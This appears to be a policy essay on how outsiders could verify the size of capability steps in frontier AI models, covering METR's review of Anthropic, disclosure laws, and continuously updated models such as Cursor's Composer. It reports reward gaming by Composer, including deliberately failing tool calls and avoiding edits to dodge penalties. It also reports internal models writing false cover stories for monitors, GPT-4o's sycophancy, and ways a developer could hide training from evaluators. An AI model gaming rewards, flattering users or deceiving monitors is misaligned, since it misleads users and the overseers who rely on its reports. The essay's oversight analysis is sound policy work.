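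Jacob Brinton calculated from METR's chart that Anthropic's best internal model led its best public model by an average of about 5 points from late February to late September. METR's summary gives growth rates but no average gap. Brinton's figure is plausible, since 5 points is about ten weeks of progress at 27 points a year, and Anthropic held Mythos back for four months. The average doesn't show how much the gap varied. If the gap grew steadily from zero and closed with each release, it would have to reach 10 points just before the release to average 5.

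Five points on AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, may also differ from five on Epoch AI's own. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's version contains more programming and agent tasks. Mythos looked like six months of progress in two months on AECI, but outside estimates of its score on Epoch AI's index put it on the existing trend.

### What Anthropic kept back

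METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers can see METR's conclusions and the benchmark analysis, but not its estimates of algorithmic progress or details of possible bottlenecks. METR could at least disclose where its findings depended on something redacted.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. This worry is reasonable for anyone who wants slower progress, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would make the same argument.

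According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would have helped outsiders judge claims about pauses, because a company that stops one training run can use the same chips for another.

### What employees told Axios

On 24 November, Axios reported that some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic doubted that their companies' most capable models could be released safely. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who described unreleased models far more capable than anything on sale (Freedom Bunker, *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control*, 2026). Some of these models had hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Employees disagreed about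 whether to keep such models for internal use, and some wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Outsiders need to know about internal models because a model can be unsafe even if it is never released.

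The number of sources makes it likely that the gap is real and that many employees are worried about it. It doesn't show how large any step was, because "far more capable" is not a measurement and outsiders can't test the models. Inc. Russia makes the same point about the dangers the employees described. There is some public evidence of what the models can do. The week before, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. He built the proof with an unreleased version of Claude. A result like that shows high ability in one field, but it doesn't show when the ability appeared or how good the previous internal model was.

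### Documents that companies publish

A system card is a report on a model's abilities and risks that its developer publishes at release. California and New York already require these cards for frontier models, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A card can contain clues about internal progress. For example, Anthropic published its estimate of 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But the developer writes the card itself and may never produce one for a model it keeps internal.

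Anthropic's regular risk reports also cover internal models, but the public versions can leave out a lot. In the public version of its August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research, according to Brinsa. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast. The public statement was literally correct, but it gave readers little idea how close the speed-up was to double.

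METR said Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration in AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Nobody could have checked this using only the public version of the report.

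OpenAI's log-perplexity curve gives outsiders a view of pretraining, including some progress that has not reached the public. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation because they lack the models and the company's private test code. OpenAI could also leave out a model, publish its score late or stop publishing scores. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* complains that Anthropic had released less detailed data than OpenAI on how well AI does the company's internal work.

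### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access similar to an employee's, and could see which models exist, when staff began to use them and what the company plans to train next. Amodei wrote in his November essay that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. McCandlish says METR's eleven-week project began earlier and is separate. The four outside organisations that OpenAI has agreed to admit will start with its safeguards.

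METR had already tested internal models at several companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. The companies approved which private evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

Evaluators can miss what a company does not show them, and they may hesitate to criticise it because it can end their access. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. One member of its team had also received a job offer from Anthropic. That person declined it, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the work.

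There may also be too few evaluators whom both companies and the public trust. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* refers to METR's "monopoly on trust". The Decoder reports that Anthropic has proposed that evaluators have no financial ties to the companies they assess, and has also proposed a rating and assignment system to stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator.

### Reports that the law requires

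California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. If a company finishes a new model every five weeks, each quarterly summary covers two or three models. The law does not require developers to report the size of each step in capability, and it exempts the summaries from public-records requests, so journalists and researchers can't check them.

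The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A company can also formally comply while promising little. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the compliance framework Anthropic wrote alongside its main safety policy has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

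A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would adopt much of this system, including reports on internal use and the right to redact. thezvi warns in *AI #179 Part 2* that enforcement would depend on a single official in the Commerce Department. If that official took no interest, the states could not step in.

In the European Union, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will use more than 10²⁵ training operations. The Commission can then ask for documents and for access to the model. But frontier models pass this threshold early in training. A 100-day run of 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations passes it on the third day, so the Commission can infer little from the notice about how large a step to expect. The duties also apply mainly to models that companies put on the European market, and a model used only for research may fall outside them.

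### Chips and electricity

Outsiders can estimate a data centre's size from satellite images, building permits and its electricity supply. The same 100-day run would need about 133,000 chips if each averaged 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the chips would draw about 186 megawatts, which a company can't easily hide.

Outsiders cannot tell what a developer's chips are being used for just from knowing that they are in use. If the developer moves them from pretraining to answering customers' questions, their average power use may hardly change. The pattern of power use might change, because chips in a large training run work in step and their power use rises and falls together. But an observer would need detailed readings from the utility or the data centre's owner to see this, and the developer could smooth the pattern with batteries.

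Compute is also a poor guide to step size. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, so an outsider who watched only chips and electricity would have missed it.

### How anyone would know about a six-week delay

Anthropic says it delayed its next large pretraining run from November to January. To confirm this, an outsider would have to verify that the company had planned to start in November, that it did not start before January, and that it did not carry out nearly the same training under another name.

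| Source | Who checks it | What it could show about the delay |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Mostly the developer | Perhaps a training date, months afterwards |
| Log-perplexity curve | Nobody outside can repeat it | A gap between models, which a failed run would also leave |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators, within the limits of their access | The original plan and what the chips did instead |
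| SB 53 summary | California's Office of Emergency Services | Probably nothing, since it covers risks from internal use |
| EU notification | European Commission | At most, that a large run was coming |
| Power use | Utilities and independent analysts | That a data centre was busy or idle |

Only the evaluators could confirm all three facts. METR might have seen the original plan, but its project ended on 29 October, before the run was due to start. Anthropic mentioned the delay in its stock-market filing. An outright lie there is less likely because a false statement could lead to lawsuits, but investors cannot learn from the filing how the company used the time.

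The public also learned about other pauses from the companies. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks and disclosed this only afterward. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI now has an internal system called Control Room that tracks and can stop the computing jobs its models run. Records from such a system would be useful evidence if outsiders could tell whether they were complete.

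A company that wanted people to believe it could arrange a check in advance:

1. It gives embedded evaluators the dated plan for the run, including its size and the chips reserved for it.
2. It publishes a hash of the plan, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the document.
3. The evaluators read the job records for all the company's chips, including rented ones, until the new start date.
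4. They publish whether a run of that size took place, without revealing how the model works.

Evaluators checking a company's chip records could still overlook training if some chips were missing from the records. Suppose a planned run needs a quarter of the company's chips, and evaluators can see 90% of all its chips. The hidden 10% could train at 40% of the planned speed, so six weeks of secret training would equal about 17 days of the planned run. The company could also schedule a run for a date it never expected to meet and then present the delay as restraint. Evaluators could look for orders, staffing and finished test runs that fit the original date, but they would still have to judge the company's intentions.

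### Whether partial access is enough

A sceptic can point out that nearly all this evidence depends on the company's permission. Anthropic chose what METR could see and publish, and could have refused the whole project. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues on ChinaTalk that nobody can measure the frontier. If outsiders can't verify internal steps, a limit on them will mostly restrain the companies that are honest about their models.

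The best reply comes from METR's project, which used private data to find that Anthropic's public account understated how fast its research was accelerating. METR was able to publish that conclusion. Anthropic removed the evidence about how it was making progress, but it let METR publish a chart that included unreleased models. To check a step limit, outsiders mainly need a list of models with their scores and the dates when staff began to use them. They don't need the training methods that Anthropic wanted to hide from rivals.

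The company could still leave a model off the list or test it carelessly, so evaluators would have to repeat some of the tests themselves. METR's work at four companies earlier in the year shows that developers can give outsiders this kind of access. Evaluators would also have to work faster than METR did in the autumn. Its report came out about five weeks after the end of the period Brinton measured, and Anthropic could already have taken another step by then. A law could require the check before a new model becomes available to most employees, which is the event METR used to date its unreleased models.

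## Step limits for models that are updated continuously

The step limits described so far compare one finished model with another, so a check before each new model works only if people can tell when a model is new. But a developer can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing its name, and the software company Cursor has retrained a programming model several times a day.

### How a model changes without a successor

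| Change | Do the weights change? | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Updates under the same name | Yes, with each update | In use |
| Training on live user feedback | Yes, up to several times a day | In use at Cursor |
| Stored memory | No | In use in ChatGPT |
| New tools or instructions | No | In use |
| Learning on the job | Yes, perhaps separately in each copy | Apparently still mostly research |

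Stored memory is a set of notes that a program keeps about a user or a past task and later gives back to the model. Two customers can therefore get different behaviour from identical weights. Engineers can read and delete these notes, but if a model's weights change while it works, they have no such list of what it has learned.

Continual learning is training that keeps adding knowledge and skills to an existing model. Its main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network adjusts its weights to fit new material and can lose abilities that depended on the old values. Developers can reduce the loss by mixing old material into the new training, which is easier in one central run than in thousands of copies that each learn from their own work. Cursor's method is a limited form of continual learning, because the company retrains one central model in batches and tests each version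 before customers get it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. It praised terrible ideas, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year.

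The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

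The combined model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users' response.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

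A limit of two index points would probably not have stopped this update, because the model's behaviour changed much more than its ability. OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It promised to make behavioural problems grounds for blocking a release and to add tests for sycophancy.

### A new version every five hours

Cursor makes a code editor with its own programming agent, Composer. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company trains Composer on its customers' reactions:

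1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from customers' sessions with the current version.
2. It converts their reactions into rewards, for example according to whether they keep the model's edits.
3. A training algorithm adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Cursor tests the new version and, if it finds no significant decline, gives it to customers.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Cursor had earlier used the method on Tab, a model that completes code as people type, with a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours, according to ZenML's *LLMOps database*.

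Cursor releases new versions quickly because training works best when the feedback concerns the version that engineers are training. Older feedback raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. A rule that required a ten-week study before every update would therefore make the method unworkable, since Cursor could release 336 versions in that time at a rate of one every five hours.

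Cursor reports modest gains. In a comparison using Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in customers' code 2.28% more often, and customers sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Jackson and colleagues do not say how many updates produced these gains, so their figures can't show the size of a typical step.

Cursor describes two ways its model, Composer, learned to cheat. At first, Cursor threw out any example in which Composer used a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make such errors deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. It would have edited less and less if Cursor had not noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

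Comparing each version only with the one before could miss a decline like this. Suppose each version makes 0.5% fewer edits than its predecessor and the tests allow a drop of up to 1%. Every version passes, but after 100 updates, or about three weeks, the model makes 39% fewer edits than the original. An engineer who compared the latest version with one from three weeks earlier would see the problem.

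Jackson and colleagues argue that real customers make cheating harder to hide, because people who need working code complain when they don't get it. The argument is convincing for faults that customers notice and dislike. Such complaints would not have helped with GPT-4o's flattery, which resulted partly from giving people what they rated highly.

Frequent updates also leave less time to find a fault before it affects later training. OpenAI took about two days after completing its rollout to recognise the sycophancy problem. In that time, Cursor could release nine more versions, each trained on customers' reactions to a faulty one.

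### Four ways to define a step

A rule for continuously updated models could define a step as the change in each update, the change over a given period, the training compute added, or the distance from the last fully assessed version. These definitions can give very different results for the same model.

Suppose a developer updates a model every week, and each update adds 0.1 points on a capability index and uses 0.1% as much computation as the original training. The model would gain 5.2 points in a year.

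| What the rule measures | Illustrative rule | When it requires a full assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Each update | Assess any update above 2 points | Never |
| A period | Assess if the model gains more than 2 points in 13 weeks | Never, since it gains 1.3 |
| Added training compute | Assess when the total exceeds a third of the original | After 6.4 years and a gain of 33 points |
| Distance from the last assessed version | Assess when the gain reaches 2 points | After 20 weeks, and again after 40 |

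The limit on each update is the easiest to evade, because a developer can divide any improvement into smaller pieces. A limit on each period would catch a sudden acceleration, but it restricts only the rate of improvement, so a model that stayed just below it could keep improving for years without a full assessment.

Training compute is easy to add up, but it is a poor measure of how much the updates improve the model's capability. In the example, the model could gain more than the 28 points that separate GPT-4 from GPT-5.2 before the rule applied. Stored memory and new tools use no training compute, so they would never count toward the limit.

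Measuring from the last assessed version, as Anthropic's 2024 policy did, prevents small changes from adding up unnoticed. But if a model is updated continuously, the developer must also allow for the time an assessment takes. If a ten-week study begins in week 20 and the updates continue, by week 30 the live model will be 3 points above the last version with a completed study. To keep the gap to 2 points, the developer must start a new study after each 1-point gain, so in this example one study is always under way.

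A change of 0.1 points is also far smaller than the uncertainty in a model's index score. Engineers can compare two versions more precisely by giving both the same tasks under the same conditions, because errors in judging the tasks' difficulty will largely cancel out. They should also measure changes in behaviour. A model that becomes 1 point more capable but flatters users twice as often differs greatly from the version that people studied. A full assessment every six months, whatever the scores, would help catch changes that the quick tests miss.

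### Copies that learn different things

Measuring a step from an assessed version is harder if a developer has thousands of different current versions. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations. If each organisation's copy kept learning from its own staff, a bank's copy and a game studio's copy would gradually become different models.

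Two copies of a model can each stay within 2 points of their common ancestor and still be 4 points apart, if one improves and the other gets worse. They can also have the same score but different faults. A bank's staff might reward caution until their copy refuses reasonable requests, while a studio's staff might teach theirs to skip safety checks.

A developer could give every copy a quick automatic test and fully assess the ones that had changed most. It could also assess a random sample, but this would often miss rare faults. If 10 out of 1,000 copies had learned something dangerous, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them about 60% of the time.

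Merging the copies back into one model could produce a large step. Suppose 50 copies each become much better in a different field, but none gains more than half a point overall. If the developer managed to combine what they had learned, the merged model might be better in all 50 fields. It should count as a new version, even if every copy was within the limit. Stored memory raises a similar problem on a smaller scale, because a developer that tests only new accounts will not see how the model behaves after it has stored a year of notes about one user.

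### What existing rules count as a new model

European, Californian and US medical rules already apply to systems that change after release, but they define a significant change differently.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the original developer's updates never create a new model. A model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run and includes everything the developer later does to that model, before and after release. The developer could increase reinforcement learning a hundredfold and still have the same model.

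According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the threshold of one-third of the original training compute applies only when a company other than the original developer modifies the model. A company whose modification exceeds the threshold becomes the provider of a new model, with duties limited to that modification. The Commission reasons that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks. It also expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present.

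Whether a threshold applies can depend on which developer does the training. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor built Composer 2.5 by training the open weights of another developer's model, Kimi 2.5, on a large collection of code and then using reinforcement learning. In Europe, the one-third threshold would apply to this training, but not if Kimi's own developer had done it.

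The original developer must still assess its model's risks throughout the model's life if the model poses what EU law calls systemic risk, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before important decisions. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties with fines since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

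California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified", but each large developer has to publish how it decides when a change is substantial, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). From 2027, a state department will recommend updates each year to several of the law's definitions, including "frontier model" but not "substantially modified".

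A developer could therefore choose a definition that almost no update would meet. But it can't quietly change the definition later, because it must publish and justify any material change to its safety framework within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false statements about whether the company follows its framework. A precise definition would bind the developer more tightly than a vague one, so the developer has a reason to be vague.

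The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most relevant experience, because it regulates medical software that manufacturers keep improving. A manufacturer needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA tells manufacturers to assess simultaneous changes separately and together, and to compare the modified device with the most recently cleared version. Arnold & Porter's *Time for a Reboot* (2016), a law firm's summary of an earlier draft of this guidance, adds that manufacturers should consider the cumulative effect of every change since that clearance.

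Manufacturers can also ask for approval of future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, the plan has three parts:

- a description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them
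- an assessment of their benefits and risks

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. Changes outside the plan still need review, as StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA’s New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* explains.

### Which rule transfers best

The FDA's approach transfers best to continuously updated models. Comparing each new version with the last cleared one stops small changes from adding up unnoticed, and change control plans make frequent updates practical. A regulator could not study all of the roughly 1,750 versions that Cursor could release in a year, but it could study the process that produces them, including the feedback, training, tests and procedure for restoring an old version.

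But medical software usually has a much narrower purpose. A manufacturer can say that the next version of its skin-lesion software should recognise more cancers with fewer false alarms. Nobody can list everything the next version of a general-purpose model will be able to do. The GPT-4o update would also have sounded harmless in a plan, since it was meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data.

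A plan for a general-purpose model should therefore limit the results of updates as well as describe the intended changes. It might allow updates without a new review as long as the model stayed within 2 points of the last assessed version and did not cheat, deceive or flatter users noticeably more often. A new kind of training, or letting separate copies learn on their own, would need its own review. The limits should also cover versions that only employees use.

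Developers can already try a step limit under California's law. A company could define "substantially modified" as differing by a stated amount from the last version it fully assessed, and publish that definition in its framework. The company would still choose its own limit and run its own tests, so outsiders would need access to both versions to check the comparison.
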